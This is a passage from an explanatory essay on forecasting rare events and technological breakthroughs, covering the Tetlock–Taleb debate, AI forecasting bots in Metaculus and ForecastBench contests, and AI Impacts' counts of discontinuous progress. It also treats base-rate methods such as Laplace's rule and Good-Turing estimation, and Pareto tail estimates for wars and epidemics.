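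Halving the false alarms can still be worth a lot. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs $1 million and, if the alarm is true, reliably prevents a loss of $500 million. Acting on the superforecaster's alarms costs about $321 million for each disaster prevented, which is less than the loss. Acting on the ordinary forecaster's alarms costs about $620 million per disaster prevented, and taking the precaution every time costs $1 billion, so neither is worthwhile. Better forecasts of rare events would therefore change the right decision in some cases, even though nearly every alarm is false. If the precaution cost $10 million, none of the three policies would be worth its cost. To catch half of these events with only one false alarm for each true one, a forecaster would need a d′ of about 3.3, more than three times the superforecasters' figure.

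All this assumes that the superforecasters' advantage holds at probabilities of 1 in 1,000 as it does in the middle of the scale. Tetlock and colleagues don't expect it to, and concede that there are sound statistical reasons to think the benefit of their methods "will fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". Neither they nor their critics know how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears, because when they wrote, nobody had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams that cope with extreme risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) more bluntly call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts in the most extreme cases, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The XPT, held later that year, was partly an attempt to do better.

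### Precaution and unstated probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb needs probabilities too. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and they would reserve extreme precaution for systemic risks with fat tails. But someone still has to separate the frivolous claims from the serious ones. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto a technology, and people have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a story must be before Taleb's side would dismiss it.

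Whenever money is limited, choosing which risks to reduce implies a judgment about how likely they are, even if nobody has discussed probabilities. For example, a government might have $10 million to spend on preventing one of two disasters, one that would cost $100 billion and another that would cost $1 trillion. The money would cut either risk by the same proportion. If the government spends it on preventing the smaller disaster to reduce its expected losses as much as possible, it is acting as if that disaster were more than ten times as likely as the larger one. People could write down that implied ratio and argue about it.

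I think this argument succeeds against anyone who wants to rank threats while refusing to say how likely they are. But it shows only that people use probabilities, not that forecasters can improve them. Ranking threats also requires less precision than a forecasting tournament, since rough ratios are enough. And Taleb would sort threats partly by mechanism, according to whether the damage can multiply, as it does in an epidemic, or only add up.

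Leaving probabilities unstated can mislead decision-makers. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff put the chance that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs would succeed at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Mellers and colleagues, Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than that. American intelligence analysts now use a seven-step scale that runs from "remote" to "almost certainly". When researchers rounded superforecasters' estimates to seven steps, the forecasters' average Brier scores got worse by 6% with unequal steps and 10% with equal ones. Rounding does much more damage to estimates of rare events. With seven equal steps, the lowest runs from 0 to 14%, so a 1 in 1,000 threat and a 1 in 10 threat are both rounded to its midpoint of 7%.

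In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the offer of a truce on mathematical grounds and ask for proof that raising the estimated probability of a South China Sea conflict from 15% to 17% makes any practical difference. It probably wouldn't make much, but Tetlock and colleagues give an example of a much bigger change, in which a president raises his estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019.

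They also suggest how skill at ordinary questions could help with rare ones. Tournaments cover events like a small naval clash in the South China Sea, which could be an early warning of a war between China and the United States. If a forecaster gives a clash a 20% chance, and a war a 1% chance if there is a clash, then her estimate for a war that begins this way is 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2%. The tournaments give good reason to trust her 20% figure but very little reason to trust the 1%, and any error in the 1% changes the final estimate by the same proportion.

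### AI forecasters on ordinary questions

Since 2024, much of the new evidence on forecasting skill has come from AI systems. Most are large language models run by a program that has them search for news, work out base rates and average several attempts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared teams of the best such bots with teams of its top human forecasters in four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The humans won every time, although in one quarter the margin was small enough to be chance. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the humans still led as of May 2026. It argues against trusting earlier claims of parity because most came from tests on questions with known answers, which can leak into a model's training or searches.

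The gap then closed quickly. A bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between humans and machines. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. On September 5 a bot won it, becoming the first AI to win a seasonal cup, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot.

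The other main comparison is ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). It also said that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026) argues in *The Copier Line* that a system could do well on questions drawn from prediction markets largely by copying, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. By August, none of the 527 forecasters it had tested had beaten that price by more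 than chance would explain.

Even with these doubts, the best AI systems now look about as good as strong human forecasters on ordinary questions. The contests hardly test rare events, though. A Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and lasts around four months. The summer questions included the price of Brent crude oil, whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on the MV Hondius. The outbreak may have surprised nearly everyone, but the question could only be written once it had begun. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from templates applied to data series such as economic statistics, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far lean towards the shortest horizons.

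Contests can also reward habits that would harm forecasts of rare events. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, 38% of the winners said they set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' probabilities, and among winners this practice was associated with higher scores. *AI Forecasting in 2026* suggests a sensible reason, which is that a very confident forecast based on one misread article can erase a season's gains. But a bot with a 1% minimum gives the same probability to a 1-in-100 event and a 1-in-100,000 event, so its forecasts lack the distinctions needed to rank rare threats.

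The systems are also weak at the second step of the South China Sea calculation, which is to estimate how likely a war is if there is a clash. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test.

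People have started asking these systems about breakthroughs anyway. After some philanthropists launched a project to end the common cold, Astral Codex Ten asked two of them how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One estimated 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. The first system's reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of vaccine research had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. Those are good reasons to doubt the known approaches, but the remaining few per cent also has to include the chance that an approach nobody has thought of will succeed. The agreement between the three forecasters doesn't show that any of them allowed enough for that chance, because they may all have overlooked the same possibilities.

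That forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a human superforecast can take a week and cost more than $10,000. For anticipating surprises, low prices could matter more than a small gain in accuracy. The Roman who might have asked about faster accounts had thousands of other questions to choose from, and automated forecasting could cover them all. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can already write their own forecasting questions (Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*). Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* speculates that much better forecasters might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, which would move some events out of the catch-all.

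Nobody has shown this yet, and false alarms would be a problem here too. At $8 each, 10,000 questions would cost $80,000. If each described a 1-in-1,000 event, about ten of the events would happen. A system as good as the superforecasters in Tetlock's illustration, set to catch half of those ten, would flag five of them along with about 1,600 events that would not happen. Someone would then have to decide which of the flagged events to take seriously.

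## The view that the rate of breakthroughs can be forecast without naming them

Life insurers can set premiums because they know roughly how many customers will die next year, even though they can't tell which ones. Some researchers think forecasters could treat breakthroughs the same way. A forecaster might have no idea what the next breakthrough will be and still give the right probability that one will come within ten years.

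Forecasting the rate of breakthroughs is a middle position. It is consistent with Popper's point that nobody can describe a new idea before having it, because a rate doesn't describe any particular discovery. It also avoids part of Taleb's complaint about short records, since it pools cases from many technologies instead of relying on one. But unlike an insurer counting deaths, someone counting breakthroughs has to choose a definition first. The researchers who have tried this chose to count sudden jumps in technological progress.

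### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The most detailed count comes from AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know whether progress in artificial intelligence was likely to be sudden. It collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from readers, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from people responding to a bounty. It also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each suggested technology, it then looked for a measure the technology should have improved and enough historical data to draw a trend.

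AI Impacts researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 100 years or more as "large". Such a jump also counts as "robust" if one of the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

Ten events passed both tests. The sizes below are in years.

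| Event | What jumped | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any man-made object | 227 |
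| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The ten are an odd collection. Four concern the speed of crossing the same ocean, and the Germans seem to have built the Paris Gun mainly to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that a gun that could fire 25 miles into the air may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth having.

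Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The full results, in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), use 38. Twelve of these trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had one such jump every thousand years, but these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the data.

The 32% is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends with jumps in them. A smaller bias lowers the figure, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. The yearly rate also depends on the method of averaging. If every year of every trend counts equally, AI Impacts gets only about 0.02% a year, mostly because a few trends include thousands of early years with poor data.

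AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", after the project had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. Two years later, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the project kept finding them where nobody had been looking. More searching may therefore raise the estimate further.

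The count also leaves out every measure that starts from zero. The first scooter of a new model raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts excludes such cases as common and uninteresting. Excluding them seems right for scooters but is more doubtful for new capabilities. AI Impacts replies that an important new capability nearly always improves some broader measure that people were already improving by other means. The telegraph fits this claim, because ships had been carrying messages across the Atlantic for centuries.

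### A jump that two trends could have revealed

The rate of breakthroughs is most useful for forecasting when nothing sets one technology apart from the rest. The intercontinental missile did stand out, because someone could have worked out in advance that a jump was coming.

The fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was once by ship and later by aeroplane. By 1945 the Lockheed Constellation held the record, at 288 knots. The Soviet Union's R-7 missile, first tested successfully in August 1957, probably flew at around 10,000 knots, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*.

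A ballistic missile gets its speed in the first few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the horizontal speed it needs to travel a distance R is

horizontal speed = √(gR/2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the missile climbs at the most efficient angle, 45 degrees. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 km, that comes to roughly 7,000 knots. A slow ballistic missile would simply fall into the sea. AI Impacts uses this to show that the jump had to be large. To be less than a hundred years ahead of aeroplanes, the first missile would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km.

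So someone who tracked only aircraft speeds would have expected small gains. Someone who also tracked rockets would have seen that they were much faster but couldn't yet fly far enough, and Grace argues that this person could have forecast the jump. This table shows the Soviet rockets they would have seen in the lead-up to the R-7, with speeds calculated from the formula above.

| Rocket | Entered service | Range | Horizontal speed |
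|---|---|---|---|
| R-1, a copy of the German V-2 | 1950 | 270 km | 2,200 knots |
| R-2 | 1951 | 576 km | 3,300 knots |
| R-5 | 1956 | 1,200 km | 4,700 knots |
| Needed to cross the Atlantic | | 2,600 km | 6,900 knots |

Even the R-1 was nearly eight times as fast as the Constellation. From late 1950 to early 1956, the range of Soviet missiles doubled about every two and a half years. At that pace, it would have reached 2,600 km around the end of 1958. The R-7 entered service in early 1959 with about three times that range. However, three data points are very weak evidence of a trend, and few people outside the Soviet programme had these figures in 1956.

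Predictions about long-range weapons were mixed. Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, said in 1943 that a projectile too fast to hear would some day be able to wipe out Washington. Four years later, Brigadier General Thomas Power predicted that only subsonic bombers would carry out long-range bombing for the next ten years. The Air & Space Forces Association's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) points out that he was right. Atomic bombs then weighed five tons, and a missile fired 5,000 miles might have landed 75 miles from its target. The Air Force cancelled its ballistic missile in 1947 and funded winged, jet-powered missiles instead.

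After the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, scientists said that a warhead could weigh as little as 1,500 pounds, and designers cut the planned length of the American missile from 160 feet to 75. In February 1954 two separate expert groups concluded that the missile was practical. The Air Force expected to have it ready for use within six years, according to the National Park Service's *The American ICBM Program*, and the Atlas missile was ready in September 1959. These experts had named the breakthrough and got the date about right. (The Soviet engineers got there with a much larger rocket, which weighed some 280 tons.)

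Grace thinks the transatlantic flight of 1919 happened in much the same way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. A forecaster who starts from a general rate should therefore raise it a lot for any record that a faster technology will be able to break once it passes some threshold. No similar adjustment would have worked for the superconductors of 1987, because nobody was watching a second trend about to cross the first.

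### A less selected sample

AI Impacts looked specifically for jumps in progress, so its results can't show how common they are among technologies chosen for other reasons. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate this using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about sudden progress. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called the jumps in 12 technologies, or 24% of the sample, "big".

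His standard was looser than AI Impacts', so he guessed that about a third of the big jumps would turn out to be large and robust on closer study. That left 4 out of 50, which he rounded to 10%. The guess has a little support, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three.

To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology had waited for its first big jump. He counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later, and left out printing. The average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has such a jump at all. Then

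10% × 1% = 0.1% a year

for a technology about which a forecaster knows nothing else.

This matches AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, so its 0.1% should be too high for ordinary technologies. Sempere used a fairer sample, but he got 0.1% only after multiplying by a guess. He also admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Accepting all 12 of his big jumps would give 0.24% a year instead.

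### The chance of at least one jump in ten years

Suppose a forecaster follows 40 technologies for ten years, each with a 0.1% chance of a large jump every year, and suppose that they are independent. The chance that none of them jumps is 0.999 multiplied by itself 400 times, so

P(at least one) = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

The probability is about 8% at a rate of 0.02% a year and about 62% at 0.24%. A forecaster who can't choose among the three rates and weights them equally gets 34%. Taleb is right that the rate is uncertain by a factor of about ten, but 34% is still a usable forecast, and it isn't close to zero or one.

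The number of technologies matters as much as the rate. With 1,000 independent technologies instead of 40, a jump in at least one of them within ten years is almost certain, so predicting one doesn't help anyone make a decision. The method helps most when someone has a stake in a particular group of technologies, as a research funder or an army might.

Technologies are not independent, though, because they share materials, instruments and funders, and are affected by the same wars. Suppose the 40 trends come in groups, and whenever one trend in a group jumps, all the others do too.

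| How the 40 trends jump | Chance of at least one jump in ten years |
|---|---|
| Each on its own | 33% |
| In 20 pairs | 18% |
| In ten groups of four | 10% |
| All together | 1% |

The expected number of jumps is 0.4 in every row, but grouping means that jumps come on fewer occasions, with more at a time. AI Impacts' data show some grouping, since its 14 large, robust jumps came from only ten events. The first non-stop flight, for example, set records for both passengers and weapons. If the forecaster's 40 trends overlap to the same degree, they are equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the 33% chance falls to about 25%.

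Technologies can also be linked because some decades are better for all of them. Suppose half of all decades are quiet, with a rate of 0.02% a year for each technology, and half are busy, with a rate of 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one jump in a decade falls only slightly, from 33% to about 30%. But the chance of three or more jumps in the same decade more than doubles, from 0.8% to 1.8%. For anyone who prepares for one surprise at a time, this increase matters more than the small fall in the chance of at least one jump.

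### Which measure, and whose surprise?

All these rates depend on what people choose to measure. Measured by the speed of a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph is a jump of 2,085 years, one of the most abrupt on record. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also measured how much information cables could carry and how far, and found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. By that measure, long-distance communication is one of the smoothest cases.

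Grace accepts that people can define as many similar trends as they like, so she puts more weight on the number of events than on the number of trends. AI Impacts excluded measures that someone could construct to contain a jump, or that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. The remaining trends still vary widely. Trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while all its other trends averaged 0.7, so a forecaster who picks her 40 trends from one group will expect a very different number of jumps in a decade from one who picks from the other.

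Another objection is that hindsight makes jumps look smooth. A researcher with enough time in the archives and enough variables to choose from can usually find some quantity that was rising steadily before the supposed jump. Smooth growth can also still surprise people. The number of cases in an epidemic follows a smooth curve, but epidemics have still caught governments unprepared. However steadily European shipyards improved, a large modern ship could still shock people in Tokugawa Japan, who hadn't been following the trend.

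This is a good objection, and it connects with Taleb's point that an event is a black swan only for some observers. A jump in a record may be expected, as when American missile planners in 1954 anticipated a jump of hundreds of years' progress. Gaps in the data can also make jumps appear where none happened. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like more than a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts thinks its own ignorance of earlier machines could easily explain this.

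A forecaster of black swans wants to know how often informed people are badly surprised. Estimating that rate would require collecting predictions made at the time and comparing them with what happened, which is much harder than collecting records of ship sizes. Neither AI Impacts nor Sempere did this, so their rates are a substitute, and probably a rough one.

### Leaving room for what nobody has listed

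A forecaster asked what will produce the next big advance in batteries usually lists four or five candidates and divides 100% of the probability among them. This leaves nothing for a candidate she hasn't thought of, so she needs to set aside a share for "something else" first and then divide the rest. To judge how large that share should be, she can look at how often similar lists have left out the actual breakthrough, since she can't examine candidates she hasn't thought of.

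Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, turns such a record into a probability. If something has happened in s of the last n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that, before seeing any data, every possible rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The formula is then the average of those rates, weighted by how well each fits s cases in n periods. Suppose that in 3 of the last 8 decades, the biggest advance in a field was one that no expert had listed when the decade began. The rule gives a (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 40% chance that this will happen in the next decade. If it had happened in none of the 8 decades, the rule would still give a 10% chance rather than treating it as impossible.

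Laplace's rule overestimates the chance of a breakthrough when many are possible but most won't happen. Take 40 technologies, none of which has jumped in a hundred years. The rule gives each about a 9% chance of a jump in the next ten years, which implies a 98% chance of at least one jump among the 40 if they are independent. Sempere's rate puts that chance at 33%. The rule's estimate is too high because it starts by treating a jump every other year as just as plausible as one every thousand years. A forecaster who has a pooled rate from similar technologies should start from that, and use Laplace's rule only when she has nothing better.

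Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good found a more specific tool while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of items so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species.

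In an invented example, a historian sorts 40 past breakthroughs in one field by source. Of these, 14 came from a new material, 11 from a better instrument, 7 from building on a larger scale and 4 from a method borrowed from another field. The other 4 each came from a source that appears only once, such as a contaminated sample. So N₁ = 4, N = 40, and the chance that the next breakthrough will come from a new kind of source is about 10%.

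We can see why this works by removing each of the 40 breakthroughs from the list in turn and checking whether another of its kind remains. One does in 36 cases. The other 4 breakthroughs are each the only one of their kind, so in 4 cases out of 40, a historian who knew only the remaining 39 would find the removed breakthrough to be of a new kind.

If a forecaster expects 0.4 large jumps among her technologies in the next ten years, and 10% of such jumps come from a new kind of source, she should expect 0.04 jumps from new kinds of source, or about a 4% chance of at least one.

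The estimate's weakness is that it depends on how the historian sorts breakthroughs into kinds. If she had treated every breakthrough as unique, all 40 kinds would have appeared once and the estimate would have been 100%. If she had used two broad categories, such as "planned" and "accidental", it would probably have been zero. Biologists have fairly settled ideas about what makes two animals the same species, but historians have nothing comparable for breakthroughs. The estimate also assumes that future breakthroughs will come from the same mixture of sources as past ones. The estimate is still a useful check on a forecaster who gives the catch-all 1% in a field where a tenth of past breakthroughs were each the only one of their kind.

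### When the list itself changes

Economists and philosophers call the underlying problem unawareness. Ordinary probability theory describes how to update beliefs when a listed possibility turns out to be true or false, but it has no rule for updating them when the list turns out to be incomplete.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, a person who becomes aware of a new possibility reduces the probabilities of the old ones proportionally, so that their odds against each other stay the same. Suppose she gives A a two-thirds chance and B one third, then thinks of C and gives it 10%. She should now give A 60% and B 30%, which is still two to one. Karni and Vierø later modelled people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe, which is roughly the position of a forecaster with a catch-all.

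The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule can fail, because a new possibility may matter more to one old possibility than to another. For example, an Air Force planner in 1947 might think a winged missile is twice as likely as a ballistic one to be the first to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, mainly because bombs are so heavy. Then a physicist mentions that a much lighter bomb might be possible, which had never occurred to the planner. Nobody has built one, so he has learned only that it is conceivable, but he should still raise the odds of the ballistic missile relative to the winged one.

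A defender of the rule could say that the planner did two things at once. He became aware of a new possibility, which should not have changed the odds among those he already knew, and he took the physicist's remark as evidence that light bombs were feasible, which changed those odds in the ordinary way. The two are hard to separate in practice. A catch-all of the right size therefore protects a forecaster only partly, because an unlisted idea can take its share of the probability and also change the odds among the listed candidates.

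Steele and Stefánsson think a person can reason in advance about the limits of her own awareness, although she can't say what lies beyond them. The obvious place to start is the rate of past surprises.

### Will the old rate hold?

Insurers can rely on last year's deaths because mortality usually changes slowly. The rate of technological jumps may not be so steady, and the choice of period makes a large difference. Sempere's average wait of 88 years counts no time before 1750. When he counted from the first mention of each technology, which in some cases goes back thousands of years, the average wait was 1,055 years. With his 10% share of technologies, the longer wait cuts the chance of at least one jump among 40 technologies in ten years from 33% to 4%. The earliest jump in his sample is printing, in 1450, and the next is the petroleum industry, in 1850, so a forecaster working in 1840 would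 have had only one jump to count.

Most of AI Impacts' jumps also come after 1800, although Grace warns that this may only reflect better records. The rate hasn't obviously risen since then. Seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust jump of any size happened by 1960, but nine events are too few to show whether the rate has changed. If the rate had been constant from 1900 to 2020, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least seven of the nine falling in the first half.

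There is some evidence that jumps make further fast progress more likely. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should stop using the old trend line and expect unusually fast progress over the next few years.

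Sempere noted that his probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. For artificial intelligence, he raised both numbers, to a 30% chance that the field would see a large, robust jump at all and a 2% chance a year if so. Multiplied together, these give 0.6% a year, six times his general rate. He said his adjustment was not principled and that he might change it substantially with more thought.

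## Whether a probability is useful when the size of the event is unknown

Suppose a forecaster gives a one in three chance of a large jump in a technology within ten years. The George Washington Bridge barely passed AI Impacts' 100-year threshold for a large jump, while nuclear weapons reached seventy times that threshold. A jump of either size would make her forecast equally correct, but people would prepare for the two differently. Taleb thinks this is the main fault of probability forecasts for rare events, and that better forecasters can't fix it.

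*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from exposures, where gains or losses grow with the size of the event, and applies the distinction to forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who gave a market crash a 5% chance gets the same score whether the market falls by 20% or 80%, but the result for an investor differs. Taleb had made a similar point about financial options in his 1997 book *Dynamic Hedging*. In 2022, Tetlock cited the joint paper as recognising that the two approaches complement each other, but Taleb replied that it made the opposite point.

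### From a probability to an expected impact

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who told his manager that the market would probably go up. The manager lost his temper when he discovered that the trader had bet on a fall. Some invented figures show why the trader was being consistent. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, betting on a fall earns 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3% on average.

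Morgan Stanley made the opposite mistake in 2007. It wanted protection against a "collapse" in property prices but took a position that would gain from a mild fall and lose heavily from a severe one. It was right that prices would fall but had not allowed for how far they could fall.

To put this in general terms, let X be the size of an event and K a threshold, such as a million deaths. A forecasting question asks for P(X > K), the probability that the event is larger than K. Someone deciding how much to spend on precautions needs the expected impact above K, which is the size of every possible event beyond K, weighted by its probability. People often estimate this by multiplying K by the probability, but the correct formula has a second term:

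expected impact above K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with x running from K to infinity

Every event larger than K contributes at least K units of impact, which gives the first term. The integral adds the impact beyond K, weighting each further unit by the probability that the event is large enough to reach it.

For example, a flood might cause damage of $0, $1 million, $2 million or $3 million, with a 10% chance of at least $1 million, a 5% chance of at least $2 million and a 2% chance of $3 million. The expected damage is $100,000 + $50,000 + $20,000 = $170,000. Multiplying the $1 million threshold by its 10% probability gives only the first term, $100,000.

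### How the tail index changes the answer

The size of the second term depends on how fast the probabilities fall. Taleb's standard case is the Pareto tail, named after the economist who found that 20% of the people in Italy owned 80% of the land:

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

Here L sets the scale and α is the tail index. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α, so a small α means that very large events are not much rarer than large ones. With this tail, the second term comes to K × P(X > K) / (α − 1), and the total is

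expected impact above K = α/(α − 1) × K × P(X > K)

as long as α is greater than 1.

| Tail index α | Chance that an event larger than K is also larger than 2K | Expected impact, as a multiple of K × P(X > K) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 35% | 3 |
| 1.1 | 47% | 11 |
| 1 | 50% | infinite |
| 0.62 | 65% | infinite |

When α = 1, events twice as large are half as likely, so each doubling in size adds the same amount to the expected impact. Because size has no upper limit, the expected impact is infinite. When α is below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before.

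When a quantity follows a bell curve, events above a high threshold are on average only slightly larger than the threshold, so knowing their average size adds little to knowing their probability. Taleb calculates that the average is 1.14 times the threshold for an event with a 1% chance and 1.06 times for one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under a Pareto tail, this multiple stays the same however high the threshold. With a tail exponent (α) of 1.1, epidemics that kill more than a million people would kill 11 million on average, and those that kill more than 10 million would kill 110 million. Under such a tail, a word like "disaster" doesn't indicate a typical size, and neither does "breakthrough" if the sizes of breakthroughs are distributed this way.

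The probability and the expected impact can move in opposite directions. Taleb shows this with the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and says that venture capital typically behaves this way. Suppose two research programmes are each worth $10 million on average. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the programme has a 31% chance of earning more than $10 million, and those successes account for $6.9 million of the average. If the standard deviation is 3, the chance drops to 7%, but the successes account for $9.3 million. A funder who cared mainly about big successes would therefore choose the wrong programme if she ranked them by their chance of earning more than $10 million.

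### Small errors in probability, large errors in size

Forecasters can also turn the Pareto formula round, to find the size that matches a given probability:

K = L × P^(−1/α)

If the probability is wrong by a factor of ten, the size calculated from it is wrong by a factor of about 2 at α = 3, about 8 at α = 1.1 and about 41 at α = 0.62.

In their 2023 reply to Tetlock, Taleb and colleagues treated the probability itself as uncertain and described that uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The average matching size is then finite only if α > 1/a. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a is 1, so the average is infinite for any α of 1 or less. They concluded that a small, controlled error in the probability can go with an infinite error in the size.

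The average matching size can be infinite because the true probability might be practically zero, which would make the matching size practically limitless. A forecaster with some evidence can largely rule that out. Suppose she thinks the probability is about 1%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, which corresponds to a = 2 and b = 198. The average matching size is then finite for any α above 0.5. The result is correct, but it applies to vaguer beliefs than "small error" suggests. It also doesn't affect a forecaster who fixes the threshold in advance and estimates only the probability.

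### Are wars and epidemics really that extreme?

Taleb claims that α is below 1 for both wars and pandemics. For pandemics, he relies on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll is about 76,000 and the mean is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths on the list, and the four largest epidemics account for about 82%.

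Cirillo and Taleb estimated α with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It rests on a theorem that, for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which cases exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, which includes the Pareto tail, so a statistician can fit the curve to the largest cases and ignore the rest. They set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated α at 0.62. But the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7, and at the top of that range the expected impact is finite and only 2.5 times the simple product. They acknowledge in a footnote that more data might show a finite average, though they think this unlikely.

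Corral's *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalysed the same list and found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, fitted at least as well. Artificial epidemics generated from that curve looked statistically just like the real ones. Corral also fitted a Pareto tail from a lower threshold of about 33,000 deaths and got α = 0.34.

The evidence on wars is stronger. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) used 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, 331 of which exceeded their threshold of 25,000 deaths. They estimated α at about 0.67, with an interval from roughly 0.57 to 0.80. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers a separate and better documented set, the 51 largest wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and its results imply an α of about 0.53.

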